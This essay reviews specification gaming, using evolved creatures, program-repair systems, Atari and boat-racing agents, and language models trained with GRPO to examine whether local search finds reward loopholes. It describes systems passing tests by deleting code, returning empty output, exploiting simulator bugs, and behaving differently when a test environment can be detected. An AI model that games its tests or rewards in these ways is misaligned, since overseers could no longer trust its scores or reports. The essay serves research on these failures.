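# Specification gaming as evidence about whether local search finds loopholes

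## Training as local search, and the dispute about loopholes

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without doing what the designer intended. Many papers on language models call it reward hacking. It can occur wherever a computer automatically improves a system against a score, because the score only stands in for what the designer wanted and can sometimes be raised without achieving it. Krakovna (2018) gathered scattered cases into a public list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The list includes learning agents that hack their reward and evolutionary algorithms that game their fitness measure, but only where the behaviour is clearly a hack and not just a mediocre solution.

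Machine-learning training improves a system step by step from what it already does, and is not guaranteed to find the highest-scoring behaviour. Some people infer that worries about loopholes in training objectives are overstated, since a loophole that training never finds doesn't affect what the system does. Others reply that training has already found many loopholes.

### A verifier with a hole in it

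Suppose a developer trains a language model to solve arithmetic word problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 99. The model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a given problem. A rollout is one attempt, sampled from the policy and scored. The reward function assigns a number to each rollout, here using a verifier, a small program that checks whether a response earns reward. The developer wrote the verifier in a hurry, and it gives a reward of 1 if the correct number appears anywhere in the response and 0 otherwise.

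A loophole is a flaw in a reward function, environment or grader that lets unintended behaviour score well. An exploit is a particular behaviour that uses a loophole. For example, a grader might give full reward to any response that contains the correct answer, when every answer is a whole number from 0 to 99. The grader's rule is a loophole, and listing every number from 0 to 99 is an exploit, because it earns full reward on every problem without solving any of them.

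The global optimum of an objective is the solution with the highest score among all possible solutions, whether or not any search could reach it. Training does not compare all possible policies and pick the highest-scoring one. In this example, a policy that solves every problem correctly and a policy that always prints the list share the top score. Someone who reasons from the objective alone will expect a model that prints the list, because that is much simpler than solving the problems.

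### Two kinds of local search

Training is local search. It optimizes by taking small steps from the current solution, using only the scores of solutions it has tried or the slope at the current point.

Evolutionary search is the older and cruder kind. The programmer starts with a population of candidates, such as programs, body plans or neural network settings. The computer scores each one, discards the worst, copies the rest with random changes, and repeats. The procedure takes no account of why a candidate scored well. A candidate that mutation never produces has no influence on the search, however well it would have scored. Mutation can produce something that no parent did, but each change survives only if the candidate carrying it scores well enough at the time. Suppose an exploit needs five specific mutations, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the score doesn't rise until all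 five are present. The chance of getting all five at once is one in a quadrillion. If each mutation raises the score a little by itself, the same exploit is easy to find.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind most reward-based training of language models, gets its variety from the policy's own sampling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* splits the update into two factors, and in symbols it comes to this:

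∇J(θ) = E[ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

Here θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, and J(θ) is the average reward they produce. The situation s is the text of the problem, the action a is the response, and π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to that response. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make the response more likely. Ψ measures how good the response was, and E is an average over responses that the policy produces. Training samples some responses and adjusts the parameters to make each one more likely if Ψ is positive or less likely if Ψ is negative, in proportion to the size of Ψ.

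In REINFORCE, the 1992 predecessor of these methods, Ψ can be the reward itself. Later methods usually subtract a baseline, so a response must earn more reward than expected to become more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for language models, scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt.

No computer can average over every possible response, so the training code samples some number N of rollouts and uses

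(1/N) · Σ Ψᵢ · ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

A response that is not among the N has no term in this sum. The verifier never scored it, so the 1 it would have earned does not affect the calculation. Training therefore never directly reinforces a behaviour that the policy never samples. If the untrained model prints the full list of numbers once in a billion responses, and the whole run uses a million rollouts, the chance that the list appears even once is about one in a thousand.

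Even knowing the exact gradient would hardly help. In a toy example, the policy is a table of three strategies, each with one adjustable weight and a probability proportional to the exponential of that weight. It gives a single answer 95% of the time, and the verifier accepts 60% of those. It hedges between two candidate answers 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts 75% of those. It prints the list one time in a billion, and the verifier always accepts it. The exact gradient on each weight is the strategy's probability times the gap between its average reward and the policy's current average, which is about 0.61. That is roughly 0.007 for hedging and about 0.0000000004 for the list, some eighteen million times weaker, so the gradient at the starting point leads towards hedging.

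And yet the list may still arrive. A neural network is not a table, and the same parameters take part in producing many different responses. When training takes a small step of size η on a sampled response a, the log-probability of some other response b changes by approximately

η · Ψ · [ ∇ log π(a) · ∇ log π(b) ]

where the bracket measures how far the two responses pull the parameters the same way. A response with two candidate numbers and a response with three presumably have a lot in common. So rewarding pairs makes triples likelier, triples then appear among the rollouts, the verifier accepts them more often still, and after enough rounds the model may be printing long lists, although no early rollout contained one. (There is also a duller effect. Probabilities sum to one, so pushing some responses down lifts everything else slightly.)

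Suppose the verifier instead crashes and gives the same reward as it does for the list whenever a response contains one particular forty-character string. A response with only thirty-nine correct characters gets no reward, so there are no partial successes to reinforce, and a policy that never emits the string will very probably never learn it. An exploit is reachable if a given search, from a given starting point and within its budget, is likely to try it and then reinforce it. By this definition, the list is plausibly reachable, unlike the string. Both exploits get the maximum reward, so the global optimum doesn't show which one is reachable.

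### Turner and Pope: reward only strengthens what happens

The alignment researcher Alex Turner built a well-known argument on this mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He objected that the word "reward" misleads people into picturing a system that wants reward, and proposed the term "cognition-updater" instead. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led up to it, such as those for recognising rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. The robot would get far more presses by seizing the button, but if it has never acted in order to get presses, training hasn't strengthened any computations that aim at getting them.

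Turner's essay argues that the theorems proving reinforcement learning converges to the best possible policy have no bearing on real systems. Value iteration, one of the algorithms they cover, keeps a table of how good each state of the world is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbours, so a large enough reward anywhere eventually steers behaviour everywhere. If a drug on the far side of the world were rewarding enough, Turner wrote, the algorithm would have you travel to get it. Such guarantees require a full model of the environment or exhaustive exploration, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner advised readers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize, because training will not produce a maximizer.

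Who was supposed to be making the mistake? Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, named the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes reinforcement learning as typically creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Turner called this nonsense. In the equations, reward roughly sets the size of the learning step for each action the system took. (Strictly, as a footnote concedes, the step is proportional to how much better than expected the action did.)

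Quintin Pope made a similar point against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. Yudkowsky had argued in a podcast interview that optimizing a system for one goal can leave it with a different one. As an example, he said that evolution shaped people to want honey and gazelle, but they ended up wanting ice cream, which did not exist at the time. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) replied that a person has to eat ice cream before the brain's reward circuitry fires and makes them likelier to eat it again. Pope concluded that AI systems should not be rewarded for taking bad actions, but admitted that this is hard when the reward function is itself a learned model whose exact shape nobody knows.

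Pope also rejected the comparison with computer security, where a defence that stops 99% of attacks soon stops almost none because attackers adapt to it. Pope argued that training usually has no such attacker, because gradient descent does not look for weaknesses in a training method and then change itself to exploit them.

The sceptical case about loopholes is partly right, because a policy-gradient update does not search for flaws. But training can find a loophole without such a search. In the number example, nobody was looking for the hole in the verifier, and the drift from pairs to longer lists required only that slightly worse behaviour received slightly more reward.

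Turner and Pope's objection to assuming a global search applies to part of the pessimists' case, but not all of it. *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky published in 2022 through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaks at one point of the first solutions found by a "real-world bounded optimization process". This describes local search, and the worry there is that the early solutions will have the wrong inner goals. A few items later, the list warns of what happens if a system were to "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize" the rewards that human operators assign, which is an argument from the optimum.

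### The reply from the record

The other side points to loopholes that training has already found. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws on about sixty cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Flipping the block didn't require a global search, because an arm that paws at a block will sometimes tip it over, and the reward then makes it do so more often. Lifting, aligning and placing the block is a much longer sequence, which the arm is less likely to hit on by accident.

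Krakovna and colleagues added that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, where a poorer one would have missed it and landed closer to what the designer meant. If so, the weakness of local search gives some protection against loopholes, but that protection shrinks as algorithms improve, and getting the specification right matters more. The Lego case is weak evidence for this forecast because the exploit was easier than the task.

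In one of the sharp replies to Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a reviewer granted that deep learning often settles on something short of the reward optimum, but called this hardly a reason not to worry, since people design these algorithms to raise reward. The reviewer found it odd to rely on errors in the real learning process to fix a system that would go wrong under an ideal one, and compared this to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because the equations left something out. The argument has force for overall safety but goes too far for loopholes, where the errors can help. If a model never emits the forty-character string because its search was incomplete, the incomplete search has made it a better model.

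Other critics said that Turner had picked the algorithms that suited the thesis. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question from 2024, credits the writer gwern with the view that reward is the target for a broad range of methods. One commenter cited AlphaZero, a game-playing program that examines possible continuations before each move, and argued that with enough search the true reward decides the move despite errors in the program's learned judgement. Turner disagreed, saying that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from a learned evaluator. A note on the 2022 essay limits it to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model. The exchange matters here because a system that plans or reasons while it works can find an exploit that never appeared in a training rollout.

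The same comments also suggested that people had been blaming the wrong feature of training. Most of the famous exploits come from online learning, in which the system tries things and learns from the results. Offline learning uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that on many standard datasets, offline methods produced good, safe policies even when the reward labels were zero everywhere or had their signs reversed. A bad reward does not easily change the result of a search that stays close to its recordings, but such a search is also slow to discover anything. Developers use online training largely because they want the discoveries.

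### What is left to settle

Much of this dispute is about motive. Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and argued that training would not normally produce one. An agent can still game its specification by exploiting a loophole, without caring about reward. In a 2024 essay, Turner wrote that a boat in a racing game learned to go in circles probably because training had directly reinforced the circling. The 2022 essay also discusses an AI that happens to press its own reward button early in training. Turner did not deny that the AI would learn to press the button again, and recommended keeping it out of the AI's way until the AI could understand the effects.

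So both camps can accept the policy-gradient formula, and both can accept that a loophole gets learned once the policy has hit on it and been paid. To go from there to "loopholes are a minor worry" takes a further premise, that most exploits lie where training seldom goes. Going the other way, from a list of exploits to "training will find whatever holes there are", takes one too. The list holds hits, because an uneventful run gives nobody a reason to write it up. Neither premise follows from the mathematics. The cases can test three hypotheses:

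- **Local search rarely finds loopholes.** The famous examples are then what is left over from an enormous number of ordinary runs. If researchers plant an easy loophole on purpose, most runs should pass it by.
- **Local search finds the loopholes near what the policy already does.** A run should find a planted loophole if the starting policy sometimes uses it, or does something halfway there that also pays. It should miss an equally lucrative one that calls for an action the policy never takes. A different starting policy should find different loopholes.
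- **Local search finds almost any loophole that exists.** Obscure planted loopholes should fall within an ordinary training budget, and the starting point should affect when this happens more than whether it does.

The hypothesis about nearness is the easiest to misuse, because anyone can say an exploit was near once a run has found it. To test the hypothesis, researchers must be able to measure nearness before training starts. One possible measure is exposure, which is how often the policy already produces a wrong response multiplied by how often the verifier accepts it. Nearness also depends on the size of the run. The model that prints its list of numbers once in a billion responses has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a million rollouts. The same model, unchanged, would print the list about ten times in ten billion rollouts.

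## Evolved creatures and programs that exploited their tests

Evolutionary search is a good first test of the hypotheses because it is about as blind as a search can be. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts, chosen from 90 submissions, of evolutionary searches that surprised the researchers who ran them. A collection of surprises can't show how often evolution finds a loophole, but the accounts usually include what the computer scored and what evolved. That is often sufficient to judge how far an exploit was from the starting point.

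### Creatures that fell over

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks that drove the joints. Sims hoped they would walk and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over instead of walking. Some turned the fall into a somersault, which carried them further.

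Creatures could easily become taller, since a single mutation could change the size of a block. A creature that topples shifts its middle sideways by roughly half its height, so a slightly taller creature scores slightly better even if its joints do nothing. Walking needs limbs and a network that moves them in a workable rhythm, and a first attempt at it may well be slower than a good fall. The search was also small. Sims usually kept 300 creatures at a time and ran 50 to 100 generations, so a typical run tested at most about 30,000 creatures. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature collapse before scoring began.

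Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. But occasionally a tall, motionless tower evolved, which scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

Krcah then scored each creature by how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better. Each was a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot up into the air.

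A tower is about as simple as an exploit can be, yet it turned up only occasionally. Luck early in each run probably mattered, because a population that happens to contain a tall block improves by growing taller, while small jumpers improve by jumping a bit higher.

### Programs that passed by doing less

GenProg, a system first published in 2009, repairs faulty software by evolution. The user supplies the program and a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails. GenProg makes random edits to the program, and versions that pass more tests get more offspring.

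*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer 2013) describes some of the repairs made by GenProg, which Weimer helped develop. A small web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The server came with five tests, for things like fetching a page, and GenProg fixed the hole by removing POST. When the researchers added a sixth test, they got a high-quality repair. In another trial, MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

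How typical was this? Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, rechecked GenProg's published results on 105 bugs. GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 of them, but they found correct patches for only two. Some of the tests had checked only that the program exited without an error code, whatever it had output. Among the patches that did give the right output on every test input, 104 of 110 were equivalent to one deletion. They removed a line or a block, or inserted a return or exit statement so that some of the code never ran. The usual exploit was therefore a single edit away from the original program. (GenProg's developers don't rest their case on patch quality. Looking back, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, value it mainly as proof that a computer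 could generate useful patches at all.)

One project scored programs by comparing their output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran. After that single deletion, the test gave a perfect score to that program and all its peers. The peers hadn't inherited anything from it, and their own code had not improved.

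Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for this story. The search used only 40 programs and at most ten generations, and it could only copy, delete, swap and recombine the program's existing instructions. Most of the genuine repairs took a few such edits, and some took a single swap. Schulte and colleagues ran everything inside a virtual machine because randomly rearranged machine instructions can do almost anything to the computer that runs them.

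Other evolved programs slept forever, which got them past a limit on processor time because a sleeping program uses none. Some crashed every time, but a mismatch between two pieces of testing software caused the crash to be recorded as a pass. Weimer advised people writing tests to ask first whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass. This is a simple way to check for the exploits nearest to any starting point, because a random edit can easily turn a working program into one of these.

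### Bugs in simulated physics

Sims also tried to evolve swimmers, and some of them shot through the water at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator was using Euler's method, which moves everything forward in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The errors are small for slow movements and grow for fast ones. A weight on a spring shows how. Under Euler's method, every step multiplies the weight's energy by

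1 + (ωΔt)²

where Δt is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. The energy should stay constant. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 0.4% per step, and one that bounces five times a second gains about 10%. Sims's swimmers were more complicated than springs, but if their errors behaved in a similar way, a creature that twitched slightly faster would have got slightly more free energy. In that case evolution could reach the exploit by degrees.

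When Sims scored creatures on jumping, some evolved to knock two of their own corners together in a way that triggered a collision error and flung them into the air. In NERO, a video game with evolving robots, players were supposed to build walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. Instead, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that took them straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine.

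Nick Cheney's soft robots exploited a shortcut meant to save computer time. The simulator used finer time steps for robots with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable, and coarser steps for robots with few. The robots that evolved had only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force, and the robots vibrated across the floor. Losing a cell is a small change, and each loss would have made the time steps slightly coarser. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and adjusted the time-step calculation. The same system also produced robots that crawled like inchworms and galloped like horses.

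The quickest exploit came from a program for braking aircraft. In 1997 Robert Feldt set out to evolve software for stopping aircraft with a cable on a carrier deck. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes the scoring. The evolved program chose a new brake pressure every ten metres of cable. Its score was the sum of penalties for stopping in the wrong place and for putting too much force on the cable, the aircraft's hook or the pilot, so a perfect program would score zero. A program that failed to stop the aircraft in time got a large fixed penalty plus a smaller one proportional to the aircraft's remaining speed, so programs that nearly stopped it scored better than those that barely slowed it.

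Feldt expected a long wait, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the memory allotted to it and rolled over to zero. The simulator sometimes calculated that there was no force on anything, and gave a perfect score to a brake that would have torn the aircraft apart. The search didn't need a slope of gradually improving scores to find this loophole. In the experiments Feldt later published, the programs could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and a few multiplications are enough to make a very large number.

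Those later experiments, presumably run after Feldt had repaired the simulator, show how much harder the real task was. Feldt gave each run 1,000 programs and 200 generations, and kept the best program from each of 400 runs. Most of these programs still had trouble braking light, fast aircraft without exceeding the deceleration limit. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) warned that the evaluation software must be free of errors, because every evolved program depends on it.

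### Why random changes were enough

Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often functionally simpler than the task. In one clear example, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted simulated animals to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison, so they changed which objects were which every generation to keep the animals from being born knowing. The networks that did best had almost no connections and ignored most of what the animal could see. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get everything right by reversing its response to the last object.

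Local search is also more likely to find a behaviour that can take many forms. Watson and Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and expected a well-known design in which the robot steers with small corrections. Many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. The researchers worked out that a huge range of network settings produced spinning, while the expected design needed a delicate balance that very few settings provided. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and in some ways a better one, but the same reasoning applies to exploits. Far more changes to a faulty sorting program will make it return nothing than will correct its sorting.

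A score that rewards partial progress helps a search find exploits that take several steps, as with the falling creatures and presumably the twitching swimmers. But the program repairs did not require one. Qi and colleagues point out that most of GenProg's bugs came with only one failing test. The original program already passed the other tests, so there was no partial success to reward, and the search became little better than random guessing. RSRepair, which guesses at random, reportedly found patches faster and with fewer attempts than GenProg. If one random edit in a hundred disables the code that makes a test fail, a search that tries 400 edits will find about four such patches without any guidance.

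The way a designer encodes solutions determines which changes count as small steps. In 1997 students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares at almost any distance because its output units used an exponential function. It won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to enlarge their copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. Evolution could not have produced this move if the network's output had been limited to nearby squares.

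Evolution can also sometimes reach a behaviour through mutations that lower the score. Lenski and colleagues studied self-copying programs that could evolve to check whether two 32-bit numbers were equal, the most complex of the available logical functions. This function evolved in about half of the populations. In two cases, an earlier mutation had halved the organism's fitness, and a later mutation made that change part of the solution. The other half of the populations never evolved the function, as one would expect if completing a long path depends on luck and the amount of search.

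Path length may also affect how long a search takes. Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm when a change to the simulator disabled the arm's main motor. The search still found a solution, one that resembled an exploit, but it took five times as long as before. The new controllers turned the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round, and repeated this until the arm reached the target.

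Several of the exploits reached the highest possible score. The empty list passed every sorting test, and the overflowing brake could get a penalty of zero. Reaching a global optimum only shows that a top-scoring solution was within reach, not that evolution is a global search. Correct sorting would also have passed every test, but the search settled on the empty list because it was closer. Random guessing can also get a perfect score if enough of the nearby edits earn one.

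When the score had no upper limit, the search seems to have stopped well short of the best exploit. Sims's land creatures gained a modest burst of speed by falling over. If their simulator had the same collision bug that later launched the jumpers into the air, a search that compared every possible body would probably have found one that used the bug to go much faster.

### What patching did

Some patches worked the first time. In the food experiment, the networks' trick stopped working once the researchers put the objects in random order. Charles Ofria had more trouble patching his study of how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates.

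These organisms could perform computational tasks that made their code run faster and so let them replicate faster. Ofria wanted to hold replication rates steady and watch only for robustness to mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This worked for a while, but then replication rates began to rise.

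The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. The system therefore measured no improvement and let these organisms through. In the main population, where the inputs were different, the organisms replicated quickly. Because the filter had deleted every mutant that replicated quickly in both environments, the only improvements that could accumulate were those that didn't show up in the test.

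Ofria's first patch was to draw the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so that an organism could no longer tell the two environments apart. Things improved, but replication rates kept climbing. Now the organisms used the randomness to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. In a simple model, an organism that performs a task with probability p passes the test with probability 1 − p, and then benefits from the task in normal life with probability p. Its expected advantage is proportional to

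p(1 − p)

which is zero if it never performs the task or always does, and greatest at one half. Any value in between beats both extremes, so evolution could approach the best value in small steps. The patch had closed the old loophole and left a different one that was just as easy to climb towards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each family line and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

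William Punch worked with a group of physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. They scored candidates with a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The best candidate had all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this and ran the search again. It found another candidate with an excellent score that broke a different law of physics, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

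The well-tested model had presumably worked for the arrangements that physicists normally give it, but the search scored arrangements that no physicist would have tried. Patching the model for one of them did not fix the others. Other searches also produced unphysical results. An evolved lens system outperformed two known families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, and got high-scoring layouts that an expert dismissed as absurd.

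For GenProg, Lehman and colleagues report that better tests, or bans on certain behaviours, eventually led to properly repaired programs in every case they describe. But when Qi and colleagues studied a larger set of bugs, they corrected the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and reran every search that had produced one, and the new searches found no patches. One possible reason is that GenProg could not make the edits needed for correct patches. A later repair system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could make only three of those patches. Another possible reason is that GenProg's search was too inefficient to find correct patches.

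The two results fit a rule of thumb from Weimer's talk, that a repair is only as good as the technique or the tests, whichever is worse. On the web server, adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair because the search could already find one. On most of the 105 bugs, better tests ruled out the exploits, and the search could not find any other repair.

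## Game-playing agents: a circling boat, a Q*bert bug and hide-and-seek

Many of the exploits that evolved programs found were only a mutation or two from the starting point. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers reported three well-known exploits by game-playing neural networks, which took very different amounts of luck and training to reach. A boat circled for points instead of racing, an Atari player triggered a bug worth nearly a million points, and a team of seekers learned to ride on top of a box. None of these agents learned from human play. Their networks were tiny by today's standards, and the two whose sizes were published had fewer than two million parameters.

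### The boat that circled

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that rewards players for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progressing around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company included the game in an internal racing benchmark because it assumed a high score would go with finishing quickly. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and kept knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

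OpenAI did not describe how the circling developed, but the scoring suggests a likely path. An untrained boat wanders and sometimes hits a target, and training then makes whatever it just did more likely. A boat that turns after a hit stays near where it scored, so it may hit another target, or the same one once it reappears. Part of a circle can earn some points, a full circle more, and a well-timed circle more still.

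Racing also raised the score gradually, since the course had targets too. But a racing boat has to learn one new stretch of water after another, while a boat in the lagoon can repeat a single manoeuvre. Circling also scored higher than racing, so even a search that compared every possible policy would have ranked it above racing. The case shows that frequent small rewards can lead a local search to an exploit, but it can't show whether the search settled on circling because it was easy to reach or because it scored best.

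Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, described the targets as a shaping reward, which is a payment along the way that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it has a particular form called potential-based. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as the distance covered around the track, and pays

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the payments around any closed circuit add up to zero, because the boat loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Circling the lagoon would then have earned nothing.

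A simpler version of the game separates the effect of a loophole's nearness from the effect of its reward. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small looped track on which the agent moves one tile at a time and gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as many points as doing laps. The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run, and both learned to step back and forth instead of completing the race.

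Since the exploit scored no higher than racing as intended, its score can't explain why the agents chose it. A likelier reason is that an agent that has just stepped back has already learned how to earn its next 3 points, while an agent that moves on reaches tiles where it hasn't yet learned what to do.

Language models have since done the same thing. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO to train four models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a text version of the track. Before training, all four played badly, and their scores did not overstate their progress. After training, all four stepped on and off a single arrow tile. The two largest earned about 22 points per game and made almost no net progress. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, went round the track properly with no training on it and no description of the task, and earned about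 24. The trained models never sampled a full lap, so GRPO had no laps to reinforce.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, trained ten small networks to race by rewarding true progress. They then looked for the exploit by changing each network's weights in small steps that kept the arrow-tile score roughly constant while making the agent behave as differently as possible. Three of the ten agents ended up stepping on and off one tile. In those networks, a path with no large drop in score led from racing to the exploit. Ordinary training might never take that path, because it doesn't reward behaving differently.

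### The Q*bert bug

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could learn to play Atari games from the screen image. The method keeps a single network, here with 1.7 million parameters that start at random values. At each step, the computer makes 798 variants of the network by adding random noise to every parameter. Each variant plays one game. The computer ranks them by score and moves the network towards a weighted average of the best 50:

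θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + σ · Σ wⱼ εⱼ

Here θ is the list of parameters, σ sets the size of the noise, εⱼ is the noise that produced the j-th best variant, and wⱼ is that variant's weight. With 50 parents, the best variant gets about 8% of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02%. These weights depend only on rank, so the top variant gets the same weight whether it wins by ten points or a million. One lucky game therefore has little effect, and the network learns an exploit only if variants that use it keep ranking near the top.

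In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, avoiding enemies, and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. Chrabaszcz and colleagues described two unusual strategies that evolved.

In one, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It let an enemy come right up to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the trick.

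In the other, the agent completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game didn't move on to the second level, the cubes began to blink, and the score rose rapidly to nearly a million points by the time limit.

They ran the method three times and tested each final network on 30 games. They did the same with a rival evolution strategy that OpenAI published in 2017, which estimates a slope from the ranks of all the variants. The calculation is essentially the same as in REINFORCE, but the randomness is added to the parameters instead of the actions. The table gives the mean score of each run, best first. The hours are for training on 800 processors.

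| Method | After 1 hour | After 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s evolution strategy | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

Only one run of the older method found the bug, and even that run did not find it reliably. Its final network got a low score in 22 of its 30 test games, although the games differed only in a short random delay at the start. The other eight games must have averaged close to a million points to produce a mean of 263,242. There was no sign of the bug in the scores after one hour, so a developer who had stopped then would have had no reason to suspect it.

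It is unclear whether the bug was already known. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said in the BBC's "AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game" that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and probably wouldn't occur in the arcade version, but he did not know the Atari code.

Some Atari players did recognise the bug. In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player recalled triggering it by accident often enough to be sure it was a fault in the game. It seemed to happen when the player moved the joystick during the end-of-level bonus while an enemy was still on the board, and the player usually died before gaining anything from it. The same player already knew the trick of luring an enemy off the pyramid. Another player later reproduced the bug on a real console by pausing for a split second when the level ended and then moving.

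These recollections help explain the discovery. Completing the first level earns points, so ordinary training brings an agent to where the bug can happen. The network also chooses a joystick position at every decision, even just after a level ends, so it may well keep moving through the bonus without having learned to. The agent probably needed luck only to get the timing and position right.

### Ordinary good play that the search missed

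The same evolution strategy did badly at some much simpler tasks. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested eight games, and in Seaquest and Enduro, most runs of both methods converged on similar poor strategies.

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must come up for air. The evolved agents dived to the bottom and shot left and right, occasionally hitting something, until they ran out of oxygen. After five hours, the three runs of the older method averaged 2,850, 1,203 and 947 points, and the rival method's runs averaged 1,424, 1,040 and 960. In the driving game Enduro, the agents held the car in the middle of the road, accelerated and bounced back whenever they hit a car in front. No run of either method averaged more than about 115 points. Both strategies are easy to reach and score far better than random play, which makes them hard to leave.

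Conti, Madhavan and colleagues had seen the same thing in Seaquest with OpenAI's method (*Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Its median score over five runs was 960, which is what an agent scores if it never comes up for air. The submarine gives up points for a few moments while it surfaces, and it benefits only if it reaches the top and goes back to shooting. If a network just drifts upwards a little sooner, it hits fewer fish and still runs out of air.

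To test this explanation, Conti and colleagues ignored the game score and rewarded agents for behaving differently from earlier agents. All five runs learned to surface, although the median score rose only to about 1,045 because nothing rewarded good shooting. When the researchers rewarded both novelty and score, the median rose to about 2,330. So the network was capable of surfacing, and the earlier search had failed only because it hadn't found a way to reach that behavior.

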